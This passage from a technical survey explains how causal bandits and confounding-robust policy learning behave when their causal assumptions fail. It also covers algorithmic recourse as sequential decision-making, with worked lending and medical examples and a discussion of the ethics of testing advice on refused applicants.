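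The objection matters when fair software takes over from an unfair decision-maker, which is probably the usual case. It doesn't apply to a policy that has been fair from the beginning, because the twin would have had the same chance of each past action.

The software's correction then depends on when its records begin. If they begin in the first year, the software treats the refusal as a past action and leaves it fixed. If they begin in the second year, step 2 of the algorithm compares the group averages of 620 and 675, gives the twin a score of 675 and corrects for all 55 points. A bank that knows its old decisions were biased could therefore start the records after the last of them. This works well when the officer refused everyone in group B. If some members had received loans, the software would add the same correction to their scores as to the scores of those who were refused.

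## What happens to bandits and reinforcement learning when the causal assumptions fail?

Most guarantees for causal bandits and fair reinforcement learning assume a correct causal graph, no hidden confounders and equations that stay the same over time. A learner that chooses its own data needs a different kind of robustness from a classifier, because it uses its causal assumptions to decide what to try next. A wrong assumption can therefore stop it from collecting the data that would reveal the mistake.

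### A wrong graph that the data never correct

Suppose a lender chooses between two payment reminder letters, A and B, using a causal graph in which a letter affects payment only through whether the borrower opens it. The graph is wrong because letter B also explains how to pay in instalments, which helps the people who read it.

| | Borrowers who open it | Openers who pay on time | Others who pay on time | Overall |
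|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 60% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Letter B | 50% | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |

C-UCB, one of the causal algorithms in the earlier fairness experiments, relies on the graph and so pools the data on people who opened either letter. Their combined payment rate is between 80% and 95%, whatever mix of letters the lender has sent. Since openers always seem to pay more often than non-openers, letter A looks better because more people open it. The lender settles on letter A and stops learning about letter B, losing 4.5 on-time payments per 100 letters for as long as it continues. An ordinary bandit algorithm would compare the letters' overall payment rates and eventually switch to letter B.

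Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022), in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, proved that C-UCB's regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds when its assumption fails. Their alternative, HAC-UCB, first tries every arm a fixed number of times. It then follows C-UCB, but keeps comparing each arm's actual average reward with the average predicted from the graph. If the difference exceeds a margin for error, it switches permanently to an ordinary bandit algorithm.

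HAC-UCB's average loss per round always shrinks towards zero, and it keeps C-UCB's advantage when the graph is right. But the margin is at least

√(|A|·|Z|·log T) / T^(1/4)

where |A| is the number of arms, |Z| the number of values of the intermediate variable and T the number of rounds. For the two letters and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.61. The graph predicts a payment rate of about 65% for letter B, which is wrong by only 0.075, so the algorithm would not switch. The margin falls below 0.075 only if T is more than about 180 million. Some cost is unavoidable, because Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can match C-UCB whenever the graph is right and still have the best possible guarantee when it is wrong.

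### Hidden confounders in a casino

A hidden confounder can mislead even a learner that uses no graph. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl imagine a casino whose two slot machines can sense whether a gambler is drunk. The casino knows that drunkenness and blinking lights together determine which machine a gambler chooses, and it sets the chances of winning accordingly.

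| Situation | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Gambler's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, no blinking | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

The four situations are equally likely. Gamblers who follow their own inclination win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors test this by paying gamblers to play a randomly chosen machine, and find that both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time. A standard bandit algorithm also ignores what the gambler wanted to do, so it estimates the same payout rate for both machines and does no better than choosing at random.

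The gambler's intended choice is useful because it depends on the hidden confounders. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the arm a with the highest

E[Y(a) | X = x]

where x is the machine the gambler was about to play and Y(a) is the result of playing machine a. With two arms, this can be calculated from the averages for ordinary and random play. Half of all gamblers intend to play machine 2, and they win on it 15% of the time. If q is the rate at which the other half would win on machine 2, then

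0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, so q = 0.45

The same calculation works for machine 1, so gamblers should always play the machine they did not want.

In a second example with different payouts, machine 1 looks better from watching gamblers (40% against 15%), but machine 2 does slightly better in a randomised trial (37.5% against 35%). As before, gamblers who go against their inclination win 45% of the time on average. The table shows cumulative regret after 1,000 plays, averaged over 1,000 simulations. All three learners use versions of Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm.

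| Learner | Casino | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the intended choice | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Uses the intended choice | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also starts with records of ordinary play | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement came from accounting for the intended choice. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim developed the idea of combining ordinary records with experiments in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*.

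A bank could do something similar with loan officers, whose impressions of applicants are missing from the files. If officers record a provisional decision before the software makes the final one, the software can use the provisional decision as a clue to the officer's impression. The clue is no longer useful if officers stop taking provisional decisions seriously.

### What can a learner do without the full graph?

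A learner without a causal graph could try to discover one first, but it rarely needs the whole graph. If there are no hidden confounders and the learner can set any variables, it only has to find the reward's direct causes and their best values.

*Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2021) gave the first regret guarantee for unknown graphs that is better than those of ordinary bandit algorithms. In the simplest version, the graph is a tree and the reward has one direct cause. The learner knows which variables are connected but not which way the arrows point. It tests a variable near the middle of the tree by intervening on it, which shows whether that variable influences the reward and which way the neighbouring arrows point. Each test rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so with 1,000 variables, each of the search's two stages takes about 10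 tests instead of up to 1,000.

After the search, regret grows with √(KT), compared with √(nKT) for an ordinary algorithm, where n is the number of variables and K is the number of values each can take. If the smallest effects are 0.1, the proof requires the search to spend about 40,000 rounds on each value tested. Lu and colleagues also proved that if effects can be arbitrarily small, no algorithm can improve on the ordinary rate.

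Even finding the direct causes can be a waste of time. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* gives an example in which every variable is 0 unless somebody changes it. Setting the direct causes to 1 earns the full reward, but also turns every other variable to 1. The best action therefore doesn't show which variables matter, and finding out requires actions that earn nothing. The paper notes that this conflict between earning reward and finding the causes would be weaker if the variables also changed by chance.

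Its own algorithm picks some actions at random and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on them. Suppose there are 10 variables with two values each, of which two directly affect the reward, and the learner can set all 10 at once. A quarter of the 1,024 combinations give both direct causes their best values. If the algorithm will run for 10,000 rounds, it picks about 18 combinations, and the chance that none of them is optimal is about 0.6%. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret bound is the same as if it had been given the direct causes from the start.

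In simulations with eight variables and one direct cause, this approach had less than a twentieth of the regret of either an ordinary algorithm or the method from *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (2023), which finds the direct causes first. Part of the advantage may have come from a modification that counted each result as evidence about every action consistent with it. The paper reporting these simulations acknowledges that this shortcut can cause high regret.

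Not knowing the causal graph is more dangerous when there are hidden confounders. In the earlier payroll example, a bank that overlooked the hidden confounder, payday, would experiment only with the due date, the direct cause of payment, and get 50% of borrowers to pay on time instead of 100%. Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2024) proved in *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* that missing any confounder between the reward and a variable that influences it can cause this kind of permanent loss.

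Their test for a confounder compares observing a variable's value with setting it. Suppose the bank fixes the payroll setting at its best value. Borrowers whose due dates result from that setting all pay on time, but only half do when the bank assigns the same due dates directly. The difference reveals a hidden common cause of due date and on-time payment. Some confounders between other variables do not affect which actions could be best, so the learner can skip them. With 10 variables that influence the reward, it has to test between 10 and 55 pairs, depending on the graph.

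Soft interventions require more knowledge of the graph because they leave the whole path to the reward active. *Linear Causal Bandits* (Yan and Tajer, 2024) studies them in linear models without hidden confounders. Not knowing the graph adds a fixed term to the regret bound and multiplies the main term by κ^(L−1/2), where κ is a constant above 1 and L is the length of the longest causal path. If κ were 2, a path of length 3 would make the main term 5.7 times larger. *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* (Zhao and Zhou, 2025) reduces the number of trials by combining experiments with observational data, and extends its guarantees to settings with hidden confounders.

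### When the equations change over time

A learner with the right graph can still fail if the strength of the effects changes. Suppose a bank is testing a savings bonus when a recession cuts the share of salary that people save from 30% to 10%. If the bank pays the bonus mostly during the recession, it may conclude that bonuses discourage saving.

Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Causal Bandits for Linear Models*, study temporary changes of this kind. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, and an intervention changes the weights. They measure the total deviation from the usual weights by

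C = max over variables i of Σ max over interventions a of ‖Δi,a(t)‖

where the sum runs over rounds t and Δi,a(t) is the difference between variable i's actual and usual weights. A recession that lowers the savings rate by 0.2 for 12 monthly rounds gives C = 12 × 0.2 = 2.4. Another measure counts the rounds with any deviation and multiplies by the largest deviation allowed.

Their algorithm, Robust-LCB, estimates the weights by a form of least squares in which some rounds count for less. The data on a variable in a given round count in proportion to

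min(1/C, 1/(C·u))

where u measures how unusual the values of its direct causes are compared with earlier rounds. Unusual values have the most influence on a fitted line, so this limits the damage a misleading round can do. The algorithm then chooses the intervention with the highest reward under the most favourable weights that are still plausible. Yan and colleagues describe this as filtering out outliers, but the formula does not consider whether the outcome itself looks wrong.

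If N is the number of variables and d the largest number of direct causes of any variable, the regret is at most of the order of

d^(L−1/2) · (√(NT) + N·C)

ignoring logarithms. Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Bound for Robust Causal Bandits with Linear Models*, removed N from this bound, leaving d^(L−1/2)·(√T + C). No algorithm can guarantee less than the order of

d^(L/2−2) · max(√T, d²·C)

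The part of this lower bound that contains C comes from comparing two models in which opposite interventions are best. If the weights leading to the reward are zero for the first C rounds, the learner receives only noise and has to guess. In at least one of the models, it guesses wrong about half the time.

Over 100,000 rounds, √T is 316, so a total deviation up to about that size does not change the order of the regret. LinSEM-UCB, a causal algorithm designed for fixed weights, is much more fragile. Adjusting it to allow for deviations puts a factor of C^L into its regret bound. With L = 3, just over six deviating rounds out of 100,000 make the guarantee worthless, although the algorithm's actual regret can be lower than the bound.

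In simulations, however, LinSEM-UCB did fail. These used three kinds of graph and 40,000 rounds, with deviations at the beginning that temporarily changed which intervention was best. With almost no deviation, LinSEM-UCB and an ordinary bandit algorithm did slightly better than Robust-LCB, but both began to fail at around C = 15. With C = √T, their regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Robust-LCB's grew more slowly.

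Robust-LCB needs the correct graph and an upper limit on C in advance. It also assumes that the weights eventually return to normal. If people permanently save 5 percentage points less, C grows by 0.05 every round and exceeds √T after 400 rounds. Robust-LCB is designed to preserve its estimates of normal conditions, so a bank facing a lasting change needs a different algorithm that gradually discards old data.

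### Learning from old records

When experiments are too risky or expensive, an institution may have to learn a policy from records of past decisions. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018), Kallus and Zhou give the example of hormone replacement therapy. In an observational study, women who took it had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel clinical trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because it was associated with a dangerous increase in the disease.

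Data cannot reveal how strong the hidden confounding is. Sensitivity analysis instead assumes a limit on it and calculates what could be true within that limit. Let ẽ be the chance that people with a given file received a loan, and e the real chance for one of them, which may also depend on how they would have repaid. Kallus and Zhou limit the ratio of the odds:

1/Γ ≤ [e/(1 − e)] / [ẽ/(1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ

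Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. If Γ = 2 and half of the people with a given file got loans, each person's real chance of getting one was between one third and two thirds.

Suppose loan officers saw 200 applicants with strong files and 200 with ordinary files, and lent to half of each group. Five borrowers in the strong group and 20 in the ordinary group defaulted. The bank earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $300 on each default.

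Anyone who would have defaulted had at least a one-in-three chance of getting a loan. The 20 defaults in the ordinary group therefore imply that at most 60 people, or 30% of the group, would have defaulted if the bank had lent to everyone.

| | Strong files | Ordinary files |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the records | 5% | 20% |
| Highest possible default rate, Γ = 2 | 7.5% | 30% |
| Profit per loan according to the records | $80 | $20 |
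| Lowest possible profit per loan, Γ = 2 | $70 | −$20 |

Software that treated the records as reliable would lend to both groups. The policy that is best in the worst case lends only to people with strong files. Lending to the ordinary group is safe only if Γ is below 1.5, so the bank has to judge how much the officers' impressions influenced their lending decisions.

In general, the goal is to choose the policy π that maximises

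min over Q of E_Q[Y(π(X)) − Y(π0(X))]

where Q is any explanation of the data within the limit, Y is the benefit and π0 is the current policy. Kallus and Zhou proved that, apart from sampling error, their method does no worse than the current policy if the assumed limit holds. They tested it on partly simulated data based on the hormone therapy studies. Policies that ignored hidden confounding caused harm, while theirs could improve on the baseline.

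*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) distinguishes the policy with the best worst-case result from the one with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. These policies can differ when there is hidden confounding, but are otherwise the same. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) aims for the narrowest bounds that the assumed limit on confounding allows. In its simulations, the advantage of Kallus and Zhou's method over a random policy shrank from 1.21 to 0.08 as confounding increased, and the new method did best when confounding was strong.

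These methods concern one decision at a time, but reinforcement learning involves a sequence of decisions, over which uncertainty can build up quickly. In the lending example, each past loan would normally represent two applicants, but with Γ = 2 it could represent from 1.5 to 3, or 0.75 to 1.5 times its usual weight. If the same limit applied separately to each of five successive decisions, the combined weight could be from 0.24 to 7.6 times its usual value.

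### Can a wrong graph make an unfair policy look fair?

A learner can compare predicted rewards with actual ones, as HAC-UCB does, but it cannot check a counterfactual fairness condition this way because it never observes the reward a person would have received if their sensitive attribute had been different.

The earlier letter, which gets 90% of group A and 60% of group B to pay on time, is unfair to twins if group membership causes the difference. But if the bank's graph attributes the difference to a common cause, such as where people's grandparents lived, changing a person's group in the model does not change their response. The calculated difference between twins is then zero, and the letter passes the fairness test.

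Both graphs predict the same payment rates in each group for every letter, so no experiment with letters can distinguish them. Choosing the wrong graph does not increase the bank's regret, but it can change whether a policy counts as fair.

In the experiments described earlier, measured unfairness depended heavily on how researchers estimated the equations. Those comparisons did not vary the graph, so they do not measure the effect of a wrong graph.

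A bank that cannot tell which graph is right could require a letter to be fair under both, just as robust recourse can require an action to work under several graphs. The letter that gets 70% of each group to pay on time would meet this requirement. But sending it to everyone means fewer on-time payments overall, a loss that would be unnecessary if the common-cause graph were correct.

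## Can recourse be planned and learned as a sequence of decisions?

Getting a raise or building up savings can take months, and the loan applicant's circumstances may change along the way. A bank can allow for this by treating recourse as a sequence of decisions, basing each piece of advice on how the earlier steps turned out. It can also use the results to learn which advice works, but this means testing advice on people it has already refused.

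### Recourse as a Markov decision process

Wu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *SafeAR*, describe recourse as a Markov decision process with the following parts:

- The state is the person's current features. It can include features that the classifier ignores. For example, a health insurer's classifier might use resting heart rate but not exercise, which affects it.
- An action is one step of advice, such as asking for a raise.
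- The transition rule gives the probability of each new state. It follows the causal model, so a raise tends to increase savings too.
- The reward is negative, because each step costs time, effort or money until the classifier approves the person. Other methods give a reward for approval and reduce it as the effort grows.

The solution is a policy that covers every state the person might reach. If V_h(s) is the expected remaining cost from state s at step h, then

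V_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [c(s, a, s′) + V_{h+1}(s′)]

where c is the cost of the step and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The software starts with the last permitted step and works backwards.

Suppose the loan applicant plans to get a $5,000 raise and save another $2,500, which is just enough to qualify. Negotiating the raise takes six months. The applicant can save $250 a month now, or $500 a month after the raise. Getting the raise first takes 6 + 5 = 11 months, while saving first takes 10 + 6 = 16. Both orders lead to the same final profile, so a method based only on the change in features cannot distinguish between them.

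Order also matters when results are uncertain. If there is a 50% chance that the employer will offer $10,000, an applicant who asks first may not need the extra savings, so the expected time falls to 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 months. An applicant who saves first loses the chance to avoid that extra saving.

### Asking people what they find hard

De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, include such order effects in the cost of each step. Changing feature k from s_k to s′_k costs

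w_k·|s′_k − s_k| + Σ w_jk·s_j

where the sum runs over the features j that make feature k easier or harder to change. In one example, two features both have to rise from 1 to 2, with w_1 = 1, w_2 = 0.5 and w_12 = 1. Starting with the first feature costs 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, because raising it makes the second harder to change. Starting with the second costs only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. For the loan applicant, w_12 would be negative, since a higher salary makes saving easier.

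This formula describes effort and does not predict side effects. It can express that a degree makes a raise easier to get, but not that the raise will increase savings.

The weights differ from person to person, so the software shows the person two or four plans, asks which they prefer, and uses the answer to update a probability distribution over the weights. It chooses the plans so that the person's favourite is likely to be a good one, which also makes the answers informative. After up to ten questions, it searches for the plan with the lowest expected cost.

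De Toni and colleagues tested this on census and credit records with simulated people. Asking ten questions removed between 55% and 91% of the extra cost of using average weights. The gain was largest when each question offered four plans and the answers had no errors. The simulated people's weights came from the same kind of distribution the method initially assumed, so real people might need more questions.

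*HARE* (2025) continues this work. Researchers have also begun to use questions to estimate a person's own causal model, so far with simulated answers.

### Steps that can make things worse

The plan with the lowest expected cost may be risky. In an example from Wu and colleagues, changing jobs gets most people a loan quickly but leaves 10% of them unemployed. Suppose a new job leads to approval within 3 months for 90% of people and after 13 months for the rest. The average is 4 months, with a standard deviation of 3. A part-time course always takes 5 months. The method compares

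average cost + β · (standard deviation of the cost)

where a higher β means more caution. At β = 0.25, changing jobs scores 4.75 and is the better choice. At β = 0.5 it scores 5.5, so the software recommends the course. With longer plans, the software applies this rule at each step, which does not guarantee the best plan overall.

For one person in the German credit data, ignoring risk gave an average cost of 2.48 and a 95th-percentile cost of 7. With β = 0.5, the average rose to 2.81 and the 95th percentile fell to 5. More caution, with β = 0.75, raised both, to 3.87 and 5.4. One reason this can happen is that the standard deviation penalises unusually low costs as well as unusually high ones.

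In the census data, women faced more risk than men. Under the policy that ignored risk, the 95th-percentile cost averaged 5.7 for women and 4.3 for men. The researchers chose the step costs and success rates by judgement and used the same values for both sexes.

### When other applicants raise the bar

If a bank can make only a fixed number of loans, the score an applicant needs depends on who else applies. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* gives an example with four candidates for two places. The software recommends that the two rejected candidates aim for the current cut-off score, 0.51, and both reach it. But one of two new candidates scores higher, so only one of the returning candidates gets a place.

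In the paper's main simulation, ten new people join each round and nine get places. Refused people may give up, especially if the target is far away or they have failed before. Others manage only some of the changes or wait before they reapply. For a feature of medium difficulty, an attempt to raise its value from 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 succeeds 52% of the time in the easier version of the simulation and 14% in the harder one.

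The software sees only the people who apply in each round, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. Its reward combines two measures:

- Reliability is the share of people accepted among those who reapply after following the advice in full.
- Feasibility is the share of recently refused people who reapply after following the advice in full.

Without the second measure, the software could achieve high reliability by setting targets that almost nobody reaches.

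Training has two stages. In the first, a model learns to reach any given target score with as little effort as possible. It initially treats all features as equally hard to change and updates these difficulty estimates after each simulated success or failure. In the second, another model learns which target score to set in each round. Both models use soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that is not guaranteed to find the best policy here.

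When the software used the latest cut-off as the target, only about 40% of people who followed all of its advice got in under two of the three standard ways of choosing changes. The table shows feasibility for methods tuned to about 95% reliability. Advice had to remain valid for either one round or five.

| Method | Easier, one round | Harder, one round | Easier, five rounds | Harder, five rounds |
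|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned target, learned changes | 71% | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Learned target, Ustun and colleagues' changes | 63% | 26% | 42% | 22% |
| Cut-off plus a fixed margin | 57% | 22% | 36% | 16% |

The learned target can be lower than the latest cut-off when the software predicts less competition. In one run, the cut-off was 0.63, the software recommended 0.60, and everyone who followed the advice in full got in.

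The learned changes also took less effort, averaging 0.06 when weighted by difficulty, compared with 0.30 for Ustun and colleagues' method. But that method had no information about difficulty, whereas the learning method started with the correct formula linking difficulty to success.

A smaller test drew its starting features from the German credit data. The simple method of aiming for the latest cut-off had a reliability of 43% and a feasibility of 78%, while the learned method had 89% and 40%. Multiplying each pair of figures shows that roughly 34 of every 100 refused people followed the advice and got in under the simple method, and 36 under the learned one. The totals are similar because the number of places is fixed. The learned method's main benefit is that far fewer people complete the advice and are then refused, about 4 instead of 44. However, more people fail to complete its harder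 advice, and some of them will have put a lot of effort into it.

The simulations assumed that features do not affect each other, although the paper notes that the target-setting model could work with causal recourse.

### Learning which advice works

A bandit algorithm can learn about advice from its results. Cao, Gao and Keyvanshokooh (2024), in *HR-Bandit*, consider a doctor who chooses a treatment and also recommends lifestyle changes. They split a patient's features into x_I, which cannot change, and x_M, which can. If θ_a contains the effects of the features under treatment a, the problem is

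maximise θ_a · (x_I, x′_M) over a and x′_M, subject to ‖x′_M − x_M‖ ≤ γ

where γ limits the size of the change. The best change for a given treatment adds γ·‖θ_a,M‖ to the result, where θ_a,M contains the effects of the changeable features.

Suppose treatment A would give a patient a result of 5, plus 3 for each unit of exercise and 4 for each unit of dieting. Treatment B would give 7, but lifestyle changes could add at most 1. With γ = 1, treatment A reaches 5 + √(3² + 4²) = 10 and treatment B reaches 8. The doctor should therefore choose A if the patient will change their habits and B if not.

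The optimization limits effort but does not penalize it within that limit, so the solution requires the largest permitted change from every patient, even if the benefit is tiny.

The learner does not know θ_a in advance, so the RLinUCB algorithm estimates it and picks the treatment and changes that would do best under the most favourable plausible values. With d features, K treatments and T patients, its regret is at most on the order of d√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the usual rate for a linear bandit that chooses only treatments.

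Early patients may get poor advice, so HR-Bandit consults a human expert when it is too uncertain about its own choice. It follows the expert if the suggestion could plausibly be better and would provide enough information. If the expert's suggestions are always within η of the best result, regret is at most of the order of

min(ηT, d√(KT))

Ignoring constants, the expert improves this bound for the first 5,000 patients when there are five features, two treatments and η = 0.1. A bad expert does not change the rate at which regret grows, but the published bound is eight times larger than RLinUCB's at the settings used in the experiments. The algorithm needs the expert only a limited number of times, provided data on every treatment keep accumulating fast enough.

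In simulations where the expert was right 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise, HR-Bandit had the lowest regret, followed by RLinUCB. Both beat LinUCB, but LinUCB could not recommend lifestyle changes. In another test, on fertility data from 100 volunteers, HR-Bandit put more emphasis on drinking less when it recommended surgery and on smoking less when it did not. This test used equations fitted to the volunteers' records as the ground truth, so it shows that the algorithm can recover a pattern, not that its advice would improve anyone's fertility.

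The model also assumes that patients follow all the advice, and that taking up exercise has the same effect as having exercised all along. The second assumption can fail if people who already exercise are healthier for other reasons. Cao and colleagues suggest adding a structural causal model in future work.

*LIBRA* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human expert with a large language model. The number of consultations grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of patients, which is about 85 for 10,000 patients, ignoring constants. In a case study on high blood pressure, the method did better than either LinUCB or the language model alone. *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement* (2025) uses similar techniques to learn which advice leads to improvement, and in its experiments more people received such advice than with existing methods.

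### Recourse as a route to long-term fairness

Methods for long-term fairness usually change how the decision-maker decides. Gumucio and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, leave the classifier alone and help people to meet its requirements, for example through training courses. Their software, SCARF, plans a series of interventions for each person. It minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

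- the difference between the groups' approval rates in each round
- the distance between the groups' features over time
- the amount by which people's predicted outcomes fall short of approval.

The total cost across all people and rounds must stay within a budget. The distance approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. In the earlier lending example, the groups' scores averaged 675 and 625 with the same spread, so the distance was 50 points.

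Gumucio and Zhang call the third penalty an improvement loss, but it depends on the classifier's prediction rather than on people's ability to repay, so gaming the classifier would reduce it just as well as real improvement would.

SCARF combines four neural networks. One is the classifier, and another simulates how people's features change after each decision. The third is a causal model that calculates how an intervention on one feature affects the others, using a graph with arrows within and between rounds. The last network generates the plans, and the software trains it by simulating their results. This network receives only a person's starting features, so it fixes the whole plan in advance. If the loan applicant lost their job in the second year, the advice for the third year would stay the same.

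To justify acting over several rounds, the paper proves that spreading the budget over time is at least as good as spending it all at the end. The proof's main condition is diminishing returns. For example, if an intervention of size δ brings a gain of √δ, spending 1 unit in each of four years brings a total gain of 4, while spending all 4 units in the last year brings a gain of 2. The proof also assumes that people's features stay the same without an intervention, so it leaves out the effects of the bank's own decisions. And it counts no gain in years without spending, although a raise in the first year would still help in later years.

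The experiments used an artificial dataset and credit card records from Taiwan, with three features and simulated later rounds. On the artificial data, SCARF reduced the distance between the groups over time. A classifier trained to equalise approval rates had smaller differences in approval at first, but the groups' features quickly moved apart. The Taiwan results were similar, and larger budgets helped on both datasets.

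SCARF's decisions on the artificial data averaged 86% accuracy over ten rounds. Equal Improvability, a method that gives refused people in each group the same chance of qualifying later, averaged 84%. Its average varied by 4 points, so the difference is weak evidence that SCARF is more accurate. Gumucio and Zhang do not claim that SCARF finds the best schedule of interventions. Its results also depend on the rules they wrote for how people's circumstances change, and on somebody paying for the help.

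### Testing advice on people the bank has refused

A lender that tests payment reminders asks little of its borrowers, although a bad reminder can lead to a late fee. It asks much more of refused applicants when it gives them uncertain advice, because they have to do the work before anyone knows whether the advice is good. Many of them have little time or money to spare.

Standard bandit methods are badly suited to recourse. RLinUCB favours options with uncertain results because it can learn from them, while Wu and colleagues' method avoids uncertain costs because they can hurt the person. Trying an option to learn from it is reasonable when the trial costs no more than a stamp, but hard to defend when the trial is a change of job that could leave the applicant unemployed.

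Learning from real applicants would also be slow. In the main simulations of *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, the model that chooses changes trained on 23,000 episodes, each with one simulated person who received up to ten recommendations. The paper suggests training on records from earlier recourse systems instead, but few lenders are likely to have them.

Refusing to experiment also has a downside, as it does in clinical trials, because later applicants keep receiving the same untested advice. Testing is easiest to justify when the bank has no good reason to prefer one option for the applicant, and the applicant knows the advice is uncertain and agrees to try it.

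The bank should also carry more of the risk, since it gains from what it learns. It could pay for a course it recommends, or first recommend steps that are useful even without a loan, such as saving. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* argues that advice should either be permanent or have an explicit expiry date. Honouring the advice until that date protects an applicant if the cut-off rises, but does little for someone who lost their job by following it. For steps that risky, the bank should offer compensation or not run the experiment.
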